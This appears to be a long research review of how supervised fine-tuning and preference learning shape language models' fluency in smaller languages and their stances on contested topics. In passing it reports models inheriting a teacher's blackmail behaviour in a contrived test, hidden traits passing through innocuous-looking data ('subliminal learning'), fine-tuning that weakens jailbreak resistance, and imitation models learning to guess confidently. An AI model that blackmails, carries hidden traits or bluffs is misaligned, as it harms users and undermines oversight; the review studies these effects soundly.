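SFT has no way to mark an answer as wrong. Training a model to copy one answer does make others less likely, since the probabilities must add up to 1, but which ones become less likely depends on how they resemble the copied answer, not on how bad they are.

In the example, one full SFT step along (0.6, 0.9, 0.5) adds 1.1 to the score of a helpful, natural and supportive answer, (1, 0, 1), and 1.4 to the score of a useless, stilted and supportive one, (0, 1, 1). Training on a helpful answer has therefore made the useless one about 35 per cent more likely relative to the helpful one, because the useless one sounds more like a translation. A full step in the DPO direction would raise the helpful answer's score by 1 and leave the useless one's unchanged.

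This limit also applies to safety examples, because they train the model to copy the refusal without showing it the harmful answer that the refusal is meant to replace.

Conditional fine-tuning partly avoids this limitation within SFT. Developers put a "safe" or "unsafe" label in front of each training example and always use the safe label once the model is deployed. The model can then learn from bad answers without being trained to give them by default. *Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with ordinary SFT on an 8-billion-parameter Llama assistant. Jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules, succeeded about equally often on average under both methods, but vulnerability grew more slowly during training with the labels.

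### When a comparison teaches a stance

In the example, DPO did not change the model's stance because both answers took the same one. If the rejected answer had been (0, 1, 0), unhelpful and opposed to immigration, the push would have been (1, 0, 1). An annotator who cared only about helpfulness would have accidentally taught the model to support immigration.

A single pair like this has little effect, since the first DPO step follows the average difference over all pairs. If 60 pairs in 100 favour the supportive answer and 40 favour the opposing one, the average push on stance is 0.2. If the two answers in every pair take the same side, the average push is zero, no matter how many people compared them. Bhatia and colleagues found that ordinary preference datasets are close to this, with most pairs differing more in style than in stance.

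RLHF has the same limit when it learns from human judgements. Its reward model learns from the difference between the scores of two answers, so it can learn to reward a stance only if the chosen answers differ from the rejected ones in stance or in something correlated with it.

A regional developer could in principle use comparisons to remove traits the model learned from translated SFT data, or to teach the balance of opinion in its own country. If native speakers chose a natural answer over a stilted one that was otherwise identical, the same arithmetic would give a push of (0, −1, 0), directly against translationese. The developer would need pairs that differ in the trait it wants to change, and ordinary ratings of overall quality may contain few of them.

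### Training on the model's own answers

DPO on translated pairs still trains the model on translated text and relies on the cancellation. On-policy training avoids the problem because the model trains only on answers it has just written.

Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025), in *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, built a Norwegian assistant this way. They started with a base model already trained on Norwegian text and used 1,000 English examples to teach it the conversation format. Then, at each training step, the model answered 128 translated prompts eight times each. Another language model, Mistral Nemo, graded the answers, and training made answers with above-average grades more likely and the others less likely. The translated text served only as prompts, so the model did not learn to reproduce it.

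In the simple model, this procedure again cancels whatever the answers have in common. If none of the eight contains translationese, training does not push the model towards it. The judge's own Norwegian can be clumsy, because the model never copies the judge's sentences. Native speakers preferred the resulting Norwegian to that of a model trained by SFT on translated answers.

On-policy training protects a model's wording but can still change its values. If some of the eight answers support immigration and others oppose it, the judge's grades can favour one side. The judge in the Norwegian experiment also had an English reference answer for every prompt, so it could have rewarded answers for agreeing with the reference on contested matters. Samuel and colleagues set out to measure fluency, so their experiment doesn't show whether this happened.

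### Preferences at second hand

In practice, an SFT-only model often learns from people's preferences, contrary to what the comparison so far suggests. It does so because its training data reflects preference learning that someone else has already done.

One way a model can learn raters' preferences is by copying answers from a teacher trained on those preferences. Rafailov and colleagues show that preference training ideally multiplies the starting probability of each answer by a factor that grows with how much the raters would like it, so the teacher's probabilities reflect the raters' preferences. The SFT loss, averaged over the teacher's answers, is lowest when the new model gives every answer the same probability as the teacher does. With unlimited answers to every possible prompt, copying would therefore reproduce the effects of preference training without any comparisons. A regional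 developer, however, typically has only one translated answer per prompt, on a limited range of subjects.

Experiments suggest that a model trained on another model's answers still picks up much of its behaviour. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, trained models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. When ChatGPT answered with a list, Llama did so 13 per cent of the time without this training and 81 per cent of the time with the most training. Two answers from ChatGPT agreed on this 83 per cent of the time. The copies also picked up ChatGPT's confident tone and its tendency to decline questionable requests, and became less toxic as a result. *LLM See, LLM Do* (2024) found that training on a teacher's answers also changes which answers a model prefers when it acts as a judge.

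Developers can't easily remove inherited traits by deleting the examples that show them. In June 2026 Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* described an experiment that fine-tuned the pretrained-only version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts and varied the model that supplied the answers. With answers from another Gemini model, it picked up that model's tendency to doubt that the year was 2026. Dropping the 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date made almost no difference, but keeping those prompts and taking their answers from other models removed the tendency. The same pattern appeared for blackmail in a highly contrived test, this time with prompts that led to role play.

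Given this evidence, GaMS3's developers were probably right to replace the answers that mentioned Qwen instead of just deleting them. But the transfer is not uniform. In the Gemini experiment, how much distress the model expressed when repeatedly told it was wrong depended much more on the prompts than on the teacher.

A model can also pick up traits from another model's outputs when the data shows no visible trace of them. In *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025), a model that preferred owls generated sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls as well. The effect appeared only when both models came from the same base model, which rules it out for a Slovene Gemma copying Qwen3. It remains possible in the Basque project, which trained versions of Llama on text that originally came from Llama's own assistant, but nobody appears to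 have checked whether such signals survive translation. The traits in the study were also very simple, as Nature Asia notes in its account of the study's 2026 publication in *Nature*, so political stances may behave differently.

The other route is through the weights, as in the Basque assistant built on Meta's finished chat model. Further SFT weakens the inherited training to some extent. Vennemeyer and colleagues trained several chat models on harmless material such as school mathematics and legal reasoning. After 25,000 to 50,000 tokens, the training method made little difference to the models' resistance to jailbreaks, but by 200,000 to 400,000 tokens SFT and DPO had weakened it more than the other methods. The Basque developers fine-tuned on far more text, a million examples, so the safety training they hoped to inherit may have partly worn away. But their data were different, and the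 loss may not keep growing at the same rate.

### What copying can miss

Copying works best on prompts that resemble the training data. In the simple model, a weight changes only if its feature appears in the training answers or in the model's own answers to the training prompts. On subjects the data don't cover, the model answers as its base model would.

Gudibande and colleagues observed this with factual knowledge. A 7-billion-parameter Llama answered 17 per cent of a set of factual questions correctly before fine-tuning. Broad training on ChatGPT conversations lowered this to 10 per cent, while training on about 6,000 synthetic questions of the same kind raised it to 22 per cent. ChatGPT scored 31 per cent. Yet crowd workers rated about 70 per cent of the imitation models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better, because they sounded just as confident. They also warn that a model trained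 to reproduce facts it doesn't know may learn to guess, which is a risk for a small regional model trained on the answers of a very large one.

Values may be patchy in the same way. A teacher that gives balanced answers about abortion in English will pass on that balance if the training data contain such answers. If the data are mostly emails, recipes and code, the new model has no example to copy when a user asks about a dispute in Slovene politics. The theory doesn't predict whether it will then extend the teacher's general manner to the new subject, as the Gemini result suggests, or revert to the views in its pretraining text.

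Refusals are a difficult case because a model has to recognise harmful requests it has never seen. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports that training three smaller chat models to copy refusals by OpenAI's o1-mini in several languages made them less safe.

### The case that a small curated set is enough

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) make the best-known argument for stopping at SFT. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter Llama on 1,000 carefully selected examples, with no preference learning. Most of the examples came from online forums and how-to guides, and the team wrote 200 of them. People judged the model's answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43 per cent of cases, and equal to or better than those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65 per cent. The model also beat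 a Llama of the same size trained on all 52,000 Alpaca examples. In further tests on a smaller model, varied prompts and better answers improved the results, but more data of the same kind did not.

Zhou and colleagues explained this with the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis: a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and alignment only teaches it which style or format to use with people. If that is right, a small language community could do without both translation and preference data by writing a thousand excellent examples by hand, which is far more realistic than collecting 40,000 professional comparisons.

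The evidence is weaker than it appears from the headline figures. GPT-4's answer was strictly better in the other 57 per cent of cases, and Gudibande and colleagues showed how easily a confident style can sway raters. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) objects that such results show that superficial methods can align a model to a certain degree, but not that alignment is entirely superficial. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) adds that terms such as "knowledge" and "format" have no precise definition in the hypothesis, so its supporters and critics often argue about different things.

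This vagueness matters because it is unclear whether a stance on abortion counts as knowledge or format. If it is format, the thousand examples set it, so their writers' opinions matter a great deal. If it is knowledge, it comes from pretraining, and a small SFT set may barely change it. The LIMA experiment tested neither possibility, because its raters only compared the overall quality of English answers. It also relied on a strong English base model, and most smaller languages have no equivalent.

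The model was weak on safety. Its training set had 13 examples of refusing or partly refusing a request. It responded safely to 80 per cent of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent, and it was more likely to fail when that intent was implicit.

More recent support comes from a much larger model family. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, also from June 2026, compared the production versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had only undergone pretraining and SFT. Both scored very similarly on tests of refusal, cheating and other safety-related behaviour. The researchers had not expected this result, and they caution that it may not hold for other model families or future versions of Gemini.

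One reader of the Google DeepMind post suggested that the company's reinforcement learning for safety might be ineffective, in which case leaving it out would change little. Another asked whether "SFT" here included copying the answers of a model that had been given special instructions. The origin of the answers matters more for regional developers. If Gemini's SFT data include answers from earlier models that had been through preference learning, the result may show how well preferences pass through copying, not that a developer can do without preference learning. The result also involved a company's own carefully prepared data and some of the strongest base models available, so it is weak evidence about a 12-billion-parameter model trained on translated conversations.

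## Training experiments on language: what translated answers do to fluency

In the simple model of training, SFT on translated answers does the most harm to a base model that already writes the target language well. Researchers at the University of Oslo tested something close to this in Norwegian, and others have run related experiments in Swedish, Spanish, Russian and Chinese.

### One Norwegian base model, trained two ways

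Samuel and colleagues first briefly fine-tuned NorMistral 11B, a version of Mistral Nemo with continued pretraining on Norwegian, using SFT in English. They then trained two versions of the resulting model on No Robots, a human-written English dataset translated into Norwegian by the 72-billion-parameter translation model Tower-Plus. They trained one version by SFT to reproduce the translated answers. They trained the other on-policy using only the translated prompts, with Mistral Nemo's official assistant version as the judge.

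The team compared both models with that same Mistral Nemo assistant, which was trained on many languages but mainly on English. Each model answered 100 prompts written by native Norwegian speakers and chosen to elicit long answers, which made 300 pairs. Five native speakers, all master's students, then marked the more fluent answer in each pair or called the two equal. They had instructions to ignore accuracy, completeness and creativity, and to look for faults such as wrong word order, odd prepositions and phrases that sounded translated from English. Each of them spent 15 to 20 hours on the task.

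The on-policy model had a win rate of 67.5 per cent against the model trained on translated answers and 91.8 per cent against Mistral Nemo. The model trained on translated answers also beat Mistral Nemo, with a win rate of 87.5 per cent.

The 67.5 per cent figure counts a tie as half a win for each side, and about a third of the comparisons between the two Norwegian models were ties. The on-policy answer therefore won roughly half of the comparisons and lost about one in six. Samuel and colleagues describe both models as very fluent, with only occasional translationese in the SFT answers. Both models lead Mistral Nemo by a large margin, which suggests that continued pretraining on Norwegian matters more for fluency than the choice between these two methods.

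At one stage of training, the SFT model began its description of the Eurovision Song Contest with *Basert på opprinnelsen* ("based on its origin"), an opening more typical of English. At a later stage it wrote *på en natt i mai*, which copies the "on" of "on one night in May" where Norwegian has no preposition. In between, its answer read naturally.

### Testing other explanations

Repeating the human comparison for every variation would have been expensive, so the team trained a model to score fluency out of 100. Its training data paired sentences by learners of Norwegian with corrections, and natural sentences with versions machine-translated into English and back. Where the annotators agreed on a winner, the scorer picked the same answer 85.5 per cent of the time. It gave the on-policy model 92.2 and the translated SFT model 85.7. Because it was trained partly to detect machine translation,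 it may penalize traces of translation more than a reader would, but it ranked the three models in the same order as the annotators.

An obvious objection is that Tower-Plus might simply be a poor translator of Norwegian. The team therefore repeated the SFT with four other translation systems:

| Translation system | Parameters | Fluency after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Tower-Plus | 72.7 billion | 85.7 |
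| MADLAD-400 | 10.7 billion | 82.4 |
| NLLB-200 | 3.3 billion | 75.5 |
| Seed-X | 7.5 billion | 73.4 |
| OPUS | 0.1 billion | 68.2 |

Tower-Plus gave the best result, so the main comparison was fair. Changing the translator made more difference than switching from SFT on the best translations to on-policy training. A developer who can't afford reinforcement learning could gain a lot by using a better translator.

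The team also translated the 1,000 examples used in the short first stage. After the same on-policy training, the model that started with the translated examples scored 91.0, compared with 94.2 for the model that started with the English ones. Samuel and colleagues conclude that even a little translated text does measurable harm. The effect is small, though, and making four passes over the English examples instead of one also lowered the score, to 92.8. The more useful finding may be that on-policy training didn't repair the damage. The judge graded overall quality and wasn't told to reward natural Norwegian, so nothing in that training pushed the model away from unnatural phrasing it had already learned.

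Finally, the team tried eight different judges. The judges' fluency scores ranged from 39.0 to 84.2, but the models trained with them all scored between 92.1 and 94.2, with almost no correlation between a judge's score and its model's. The model trained with Qwen 2.5 14B, the least fluent judge, scored 93.1. This is good evidence that the models' phrasing came from their own pretraining.

The study has no model trained by SFT on answers that Norwegians wrote. Its two main versions differ in both the training method and who wrote the answers, so comparing them can't show how much harm SFT does by itself. The results for the five translators suggest that the answers cause most of the problem, because fluency varied by more than 17 points even though the training method stayed the same.

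### Swedish grammar and Swedish idiom

Kunz (2026), in *Preferences for Idiomatic Language are Acquired Slowly*, looked more closely at what a model loses. The tests use pairs of Swedish sentences, one better than the other, and check which one the model assigns a higher probability. In some pairs, the worse sentence contains an error. Others test idioms. Swedes compare apples and pears, so a model with good Swedish should assign "pears" a higher probability than "oranges". A third set, from a popular book about bad translations, contrasts translationese with natural Swedish. For example, *Låt oss ta en titt* follows the English "let us take a look" word for word, while a Swede would more naturally say *Kom så kollar vi*.

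The largest model was an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 that AI Sweden had adapted with Scandinavian text and then fine-tuned on English instructions translated by GPT-3.5. Kunz also adapted a 135-million-parameter English model and fine-tuned it on about 457,000 conversations translated by Google's Gemma. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each model preferred the better sentence. Random guessing would score 50%.

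| Type of pair | 8B before SFT | 8B after SFT | 135M before SFT | 135M after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped or missing words | 98.6 | 98.2 | 95.8 | 93.9 |
| Learners' errors in grammar, spelling and punctuation | 94.7 | 94.1 | 92.7 | 92.4 |
| Learners' errors in word choice | 90.2 | 87.5 | 85.6 | 80.6 |
| Idioms | 94.1 | 88.9 | 81.8 | 68.4 |
| Natural Swedish against translationese | 82.1 | 59.7 | 69.4 | 50.0 |

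The models' grammar barely declined, but the larger model lost most of its preference for natural Swedish and the small one lost all of it. The last row is based on only 134 pairs for the larger model and 98 for the small one, but a few odd sentences can't explain a fall of 22 points.

The larger model had also taken longest to acquire this preference. It could tell correct from incorrect grammar nearly as well before its Scandinavian training as after it, but needed more than a quarter of that training to approach its final score on translationese. SFT then undid much of the gain. In the small models, which Kunz tracked step by step, the drop came early, so using fewer translated examples may not help much.

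Checking a sample of the data might not help either. Kunz had told Gemma to translate as naturally as possible, and a manual check of 20 conversations found little obvious translationese.

Kunz suspects that some of the drop comes from the style of the instruction data rather than from translation. The data are formal and often technical, and idioms are more common in speech than in writing. Native Swedish instructions in an equally formal style might have had a similar effect, but the study has no such comparison.

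In another experiment, Kunz included a native comparison, though for pretraining instead of SFT. She trained small English models from scratch on text translated from 24 languages, and none predicted native English as well as a model trained on native text. With a gigabyte of training text, perplexity on English web pages was 15.3 for the native model and 21.0 for the best model trained on translations. The native model had an advantage, since its training text came from the same collection as the test. The gap was much smaller on grammar, where the native model got 75.4 per cent correct and the model trained on translations from Swedish got 74.4. Translation again harmed general command of the language more than grammar.

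### Native against translated instructions

*Is It Good Data for Multilingual Instruction Tuning* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2024) compared training on translated examples with training on examples written in the target language, which the Norwegian and Swedish studies did not do. Its lead author had also led the Alpaca study that recommended translated data to developers with little money. The team fine-tuned eight base models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on examples that volunteers had written in Spanish, Russian or Chinese for the Aya project. It then repeated the training with the same number of English Aya examples, translated by Google Translate or Cohere's Command R.

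Whether native data looked better depended on the test. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 1.5:

| Test | Where the questions come from | Native data | Command R translation | Google translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TyDi QA, reading comprehension | Russian | 37.0 | 34.2 | 27.2 |
| CMMLU, multiple choice | Chinese | 72.3 | 68.4 | 67.6 |
| C-Eval, multiple choice | Chinese | 71.5 | 68.5 | 68.5 |
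| XQuAD, reading comprehension | Translated from English | 34.9 | 24.9 | 22.0 |
| M-MMLU, multiple choice | Translated from English | 50.2 | 49.6 | 49.8 |
| MGSM, school mathematics | Translated from English | 40.9 | 38.1 | 40.8 |

Native data had a clear advantage on the tests originally written in Russian and Chinese, and on XQuAD, where the model has to write out its answer. It had little or no advantage on the translated multiple-choice and mathematics tests. There were exceptions, such as Gemma 7B, which did better on C-Eval with translated data.

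Translated tests can hide the damage for several reasons. In a multiple-choice test such as M-MMLU, the model only picks an option, so stilted writing can't lower its score. The questions come from English-language exams, so knowing less about China doesn't lower it either. Translated test questions also resemble translated training data, and Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on translations raised scores on translated tests. A team that uses machine translation for both its training data and its tests could easily conclude that translation does no harm.

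The results on open-ended questions were harder to interpret. On questions translated from English, GPT-4-Turbo gave the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 204 points out of 250 after native training, and 153 and 140 after training on the two translated sets. On questions originally asked in the three languages, where native data should have helped most, the translated sets did better, with 206 and 189 points compared with 182. A second judge, Command R+, found only small differences on the translated questions. These results are weak evidence about language quality because they change so much with the judge and the questions.

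The Norwegian study gives another reason for caution about automatic judges. Of the eight models that Samuel and colleagues tried as graders, Qwen 2.5 72B did best on two Norwegian writing tests marked by another language model, but its fluency score was only 50.7.

Chen and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of translation from the effect of content, since Chinese and English-speaking volunteers write about different things. They translated the native examples into English and back, which kept the subject matter but added two rounds of translation errors. On CMMLU, all five models tested this way did better with these examples than with data translated once from English. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen scored 64 to 65 per cent with the twice-translated data, 59 to 60 per cent with the data translated from English and 65 per cent with the original native examples. The Russian results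 were mixed. Missing local content appears to do more harm than translation errors, at least on tests of knowledge about China.

To help developers who have to use translations, the team tried a learning rate a hundred times lower, so that each training step changes the model less. This removed most of the differences between the datasets, including those on XQuAD, but apparently because the models learned less from all of them. At the lower rate, the largest Qwen scored about 33 to 34 on XQuAD with each of the three datasets, compared with 45.6 when trained on native data in eight languages at the normal rate.

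### Errors that change the meaning

Some translated examples teach the model something false, as well as sounding unnatural. *Improving Multilingual Instruction Finetuning via Linguistically Natural and Diverse Datasets* (Indurthi, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) includes a Telugu example from the translated part of the Aya collection in which one wrong word makes the answer false. Telugu uses that word and the correct one in different contexts, and neither has a direct English equivalent. A length filter like the one in the Slovene project would probably not remove such an example.

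Newer systems still make mistakes of this kind, though fewer. In the collection of 600 Swedish subtitle translations, Kunz and colleagues judged GPT-5's version as acceptable as a human translator's in about 40 per cent of cases and better in 6 per cent. GPT-5 turned "I had an old bone to pick with you" into Swedish for "I had an old horn in your side", a garbled form of a different idiom. The researchers had chosen sentences that an older system translated badly, so ordinary instructions should translate better. They also found that smaller models leaned more towards translationese when given the English sentence. This somewhat supports the Estonian developers' method of translating only the prompt and having a model answer directly in Estonian.

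Fluency is harder to achieve in very small languages. Purason, Kuulmets and Fishel (2024), in *LLMs for Extremely Low-Resource Finno-Ugric Languages*, built assistants for Komi and Võro, which have roughly 160,000 and 100,000 speakers, and for Livonian, which about 30 people can speak. They machine-translated 1,000 instructions into each language and asked speakers to rate 20 of them. They counted a translation as acceptable if it scored at least 3 out of 5 for both fluency and faithfulness to the original, and if the answer still fitted the instruction.

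| Language | Acceptable, existing translation system | Acceptable, the team's own translation model |
|---|---|---|
| Komi | 80% | 70% |
| Võro | 45% | 80% |
| Livonian | 45% | 65% |

With only 20 examples per language, each one counts for five percentage points, so these are rough estimates. Even so, a fifth to more than half of the translations fell short of a fairly low standard. The assistants were still useful, and speakers rated them more natural than GPT-3.5-turbo in all three languages. However, GPT-3.5-turbo wrote these languages poorly, and the continued pretraining probably explains much of the assistants' advantage.

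### Native answers and expert corrections

One remedy is to keep the answers in their original language, so that translation errors affect only the instructions. Indurthi and colleagues took passages of ordinary Telugu, Hindi, Japanese and Spanish text, along with answers from existing datasets, and translated them into English. Llama 3 70B then wrote an English instruction that each passage could answer and graded how well the two matched. For the pairs that passed, the team translated the instruction into the passage's original language and attached it to the untranslated passage. The training loss covered only the answers, so the model was not trained to reproduce the translated instructions.

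A Llama 3 8B trained on this material scored 24.3 on a test of summarising Telugu news, which measures overlap with a human summary. The same model scored 18.4 when trained on translated data and 19.6 when trained on older datasets fitted into templates, although both sets were more than twice as large. The results for the other three languages followed the same pattern. Natural wording may explain only part of the difference, because the new instructions were also far more varied. One of the templated Telugu sets repeats the same instruction several thousand times.

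The other remedy is to correct the translations. For *MIDB*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues had professional linguists at Huawei revise about 36,800 examples from machine-translated versions of Alpaca in 16 languages. Only 24 per cent of the revisions fixed translation faults, such as a translated "if" that would break computer code. Another 23 per cent improved the content, and 53 per cent adapted the example to local culture or usage. In one case, the answer to a Japanese request for three common punctuation marks had given English ones.

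The team then trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the most heavily revised 30 per cent of examples to correct further data by itself. To test this tool, called MIDB, the team fine-tuned models on Alpaca data with and without its corrections. Liu and colleagues report that, with the corrections, performance in Vietnamese rose by 25.9 per cent and accuracy on questions about five non-English cultures rose by 19.5 per cent. A model trained on the uncorrected data named Spanish as a popular second language in Greece, an answer that would make sense for the United States.

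These gains don't all come from better language. The linguists also made answers fuller and more accurate, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct could probably improve on Alpaca's 2023 answers without the linguists' help. Meta also trained the model with preference learning, so its rewriting may add Meta's influence to whatever influences were already in the original answers.

The revisions took just over 485 working days, or about 30 per language. That is a lot of work for a university group but far less than writing an instruction dataset from scratch, which is encouraging for small language communities.

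### Wording and stance

The evidence suggests that translated answers are the main cause of the loss in fluency. An SFT-only model trained on good native answers might be just as fluent as the Norwegian on-policy model, and none of these studies shows that a model needs preference learning to write well.

These experiments also can't show which values a model ends up with, because they don't measure stance. The Norwegian annotators were told to ignore content, so a model's position on the death penalty could have changed without lowering its score. The two sentences in each Swedish translationese pair are meant to have the same meaning, so they shouldn't differ in stance. Most of the other tests have correct answers or reward general quality. The Huawei linguists came closest to addressing values, since their guidelines let them rewrite answers to suit a country's religion and history, but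 the cultural test measured knowledge about a country rather than the positions the models expressed.

Fluency also does not measure values. The judge's clumsy Norwegian did not affect the on-policy model's fluency, but the judge graded answers after describing the English reference answer, and its grades could still have favoured one side of an argument. The more fluent of the two Norwegian models might therefore express views just as foreign as the other's. Comparing their views would require questions on which Norwegians disagree, but the teamchose its 100 prompts for the length of their answers.

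## Training experiments on values: which stage sets them

*Value Drifts*, by Bhatia and colleagues, is the most direct evidence on whether a model gets its stances from SFT or from preference learning. They asked their models the same contested questions throughout training, only in English, to see when the answers changed.

### Measuring a stance during training

The questions come from PRISM, a collection of 8,100 prompts about values and opinions, written by people in 75 countries. The team reworded the prompts as questions, grouped them by subject and kept 50 on each of 11 topics, such as abortion, immigration, the death penalty and religion. At regular intervals during training, each model answered all 550 questions five times. GPT-4o estimated how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic, and the team averaged these probabilities for each topic. Two team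 members checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 92 per cent.

"Support" means support for whatever the topic names, such as climate action or the death penalty. A model that supported everything would favour abortion, religion and the death penalty, so a supportive lean is not the same as a left-wing or right-wing lean.

Bhatia and colleagues describe changes with two numbers. Drift magnitude is the probability of a stance at the end of a training stage minus its probability at the start. If a model supports immigration in 30 per cent of its answers before SFT and 45 per cent afterwards, the drift magnitude for support is 0.15. Drift time is the fraction of the stage that passes before the probability comes within the 95 per cent confidence interval of its highest or lowest point.

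### What the models took from their SFT data

The team fine-tuned four base models, two sizes each of Llama 3 and Qwen3, on either Alpaca or the English part of WildChat. To estimate the stances in the datasets, it also selected examples that resembled the test questions and had GPT-4o classify them in the same way. In Alpaca, 67 per cent of these examples were supportive. In WildChat, 72.3 per cent were neutral, mostly because GPT-3.5, which wrote the answers, had refused to take a position.

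The models moved towards the profile of their training data. Neither WildChat nor Alpaca was assembled to teach a view on immigration, but training on each changed the 3-billion-parameter Llama's answers about it. Training on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, with a drift time of 0.09. Training the same base model on Alpaca raised the probability of a neutral answer by only 0.01 and that of a supportive answer by 0.15.

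The change appeared early, 9 per cent of the way through training, but by then the model had trained on about 64,000 conversations, nearly three quarters as many as in the whole conversation round for the Slovene GaMS3. The team saved its WildChat models only every 500 steps, so this was roughly the first point at which it could have seen any change. The result doesn't show that a few hundred opinionated examples would be enough.

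WildChat is also over five times as large as Alpaca and has different prompts, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference between the trained models comes from the opinions in the answers.

Other research suggests that some of a model's values originate in pretraining, which *Value Drifts* does not examine. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) studied the internal representations of models from seven families and found that they already distinguished between moral concerns such as loyalty, authority and sanctity after pretraining. Later training strengthened some of these distinctions and weakened others. SFT may therefore mostly select among positions that the base model can already represent, though this can still change the model's priorities drastically. *RoleConflictBench* (2025), which tests models on conflicts between social roles, found that the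 base version of OLMo 2 put universalism, a concern for everyone's welfare, first in 84 per cent of cases about society, and that fine-tuning then reshaped its priorities.

### Preference learning with ordinary data

Bhatia and colleagues next trained their SFT models on two English preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. They compared DPO with PPO (proximal policy optimization), the traditional algorithm for RLHF, and with SimPO. SimPO is similar to DPO, but it doesn't use a fixed copy of the starting model, and it largely stops adjusting once the chosen answer leads the rejected one by a set margin.

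The team concludes that preference learning on these datasets changes values very little, and attributes this to how little the chosen and rejected answers differ in the values they express. GPT-4o assigned almost the same stance to both answers in most pairs, and under the simple model of DPO, training on such pairs should shift a model's stance only slightly.

The team's detailed figures for UltraFeedback are less clear-cut. Each cell gives the change in the probability of a supportive answer, followed by the change for a neutral one:

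| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05, −0.05 | +0.07, −0.13 | +0.11, −0.10 |
| Immigration | +0.11, −0.10 | +0.02, −0.12 | +0.18, −0.17 |
| Climate action | +0.20, −0.18 | +0.01, −0.10 | +0.27, −0.24 |

A change of 0.27 is not minimal. SimPO's increase of 0.18 in support for immigration is larger than the 0.15 that the small Llama gained from SFT on Alpaca, which the team counts as evidence that SFT sets values. The claim that preference learning does not change values is therefore too strong, even for ordinary data.

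All three methods also made the model less neutral on all three topics. One possible reason is that raters prefer a helpful answer to a refusal. These figures appear to be for a model trained on WildChat, where it had learned to refuse. A model that refuses less often will express more opinions, even if no pair in the preference data favors a side.

### Pairs with a wide value gap

To find out whether the data or the methods caused the small changes, the team used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to write pairs of opposed answers, like the two about violent criminals, for 9,453 prompts from the same two datasets. The team then trained separate models on each version of the labels.

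DPO now had a large effect. Starting from the small Llama trained on WildChat, it raised support for immigration by 0.53 when the supportive answers were labeled as chosen. With the labels swapped, it raised opposition by 0.46. The paper's main text reports the second figure as a change in support, but its full results show that it is a change in opposition. SimPO raised support by 0.15, and PPO left it unchanged.

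Averaging the full results over all 11 topics gives a broader picture. The table shows how much the probability of the rewarded stance rose:

| Method | WildChat start, support rewarded | WildChat start, opposition rewarded | Alpaca start, support rewarded | Alpaca start, opposition rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.36 |
| DPO | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| SimPO | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

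The WildChat columns are for the small Llama. The Alpaca columns could be for either Llama or Qwen, because the paper prints exactly the same drift magnitudes for both, and one set must be a copying error.

These averages don't fit two conclusions that Bhatia and colleagues draw: that DPO strengthens a stance the model already leans towards, and that it only partly reverses the model's stance when it pushes the other way. When DPO started from the WildChat model, it moved the model at least as far towards opposition as towards support, and on abortion it raised opposition by 0.90.

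They also say that PPO largely preserves the values learned in SFT, and attribute this to its penalty for moving away from the starting model. This holds for the models trained on WildChat, but in those trained on Alpaca, PPO raised opposition by more than DPO did, and by as much as 0.54 on economic and social policy. The paper gives a single setting for the penalty, so the penalty alone probably doesn't explain the difference between the two groups. The difference may also arise because PPO can reward only answers that the model itself writes. A model that nearly always stays neutral seldom writes an opposing answer, while one trained on Alpaca takes sides more often, so PPO has more opposing answers to reward. If so, a regional model trained on translated Alpaca might be easier to shift with RLHF than one trained on cautious chatbot answers.

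The paper also states that a smaller β keeps DPO closer to its starting model. This is probably a slip, since a larger β normally does that, and the paper describes the relationship correctly for PPO.

The artificial pairs show what preference learning can do, but they are much more one-sided than real preference data. In one pair, the model introduces itself as a "pro-choice" advocate. Real datasets still contain some usable disagreement. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, searched six existing preference datasets for pairs in which one answer clearly fitted a particular value better. They started with 66 values from Anthropic's document on how its Claude models should behave, and found 4,000 pairs for each of 49 of these values. DPO on these pairs moved models towards the intended value, and so did SFT on synthetic answers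 written to express it.

A developer could therefore select pairs with a value gap instead of writing them. But training on one value also changed how far models followed others. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values barely predicted whether training on one would affect the other, with a correlation of 0.05. Similarity between the model's internal activity when it applied each value predicted these effects better, with a correlation of 0.45.

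### Replacing a stance learned earlier

Preference learning can change a model's stance if the data favour the new stance strongly enough. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how strongly the data must favour it, and compared preference learning with repeating SFT. They used American survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans gave different answers, reworded many of them in 25 ways, and built training sets in which the share of Democratic answers ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on each set, producing eleven models whose answers ranged from almost entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic, and then trained each model again.

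A second round of SFT on a roughly balanced set brought all eleven models to an even split, whatever they had learned before. DPO on a balanced set left them close to where they had started. DPO brought a strongly partisan model back to the middle only when the other side had a clear majority in the data.

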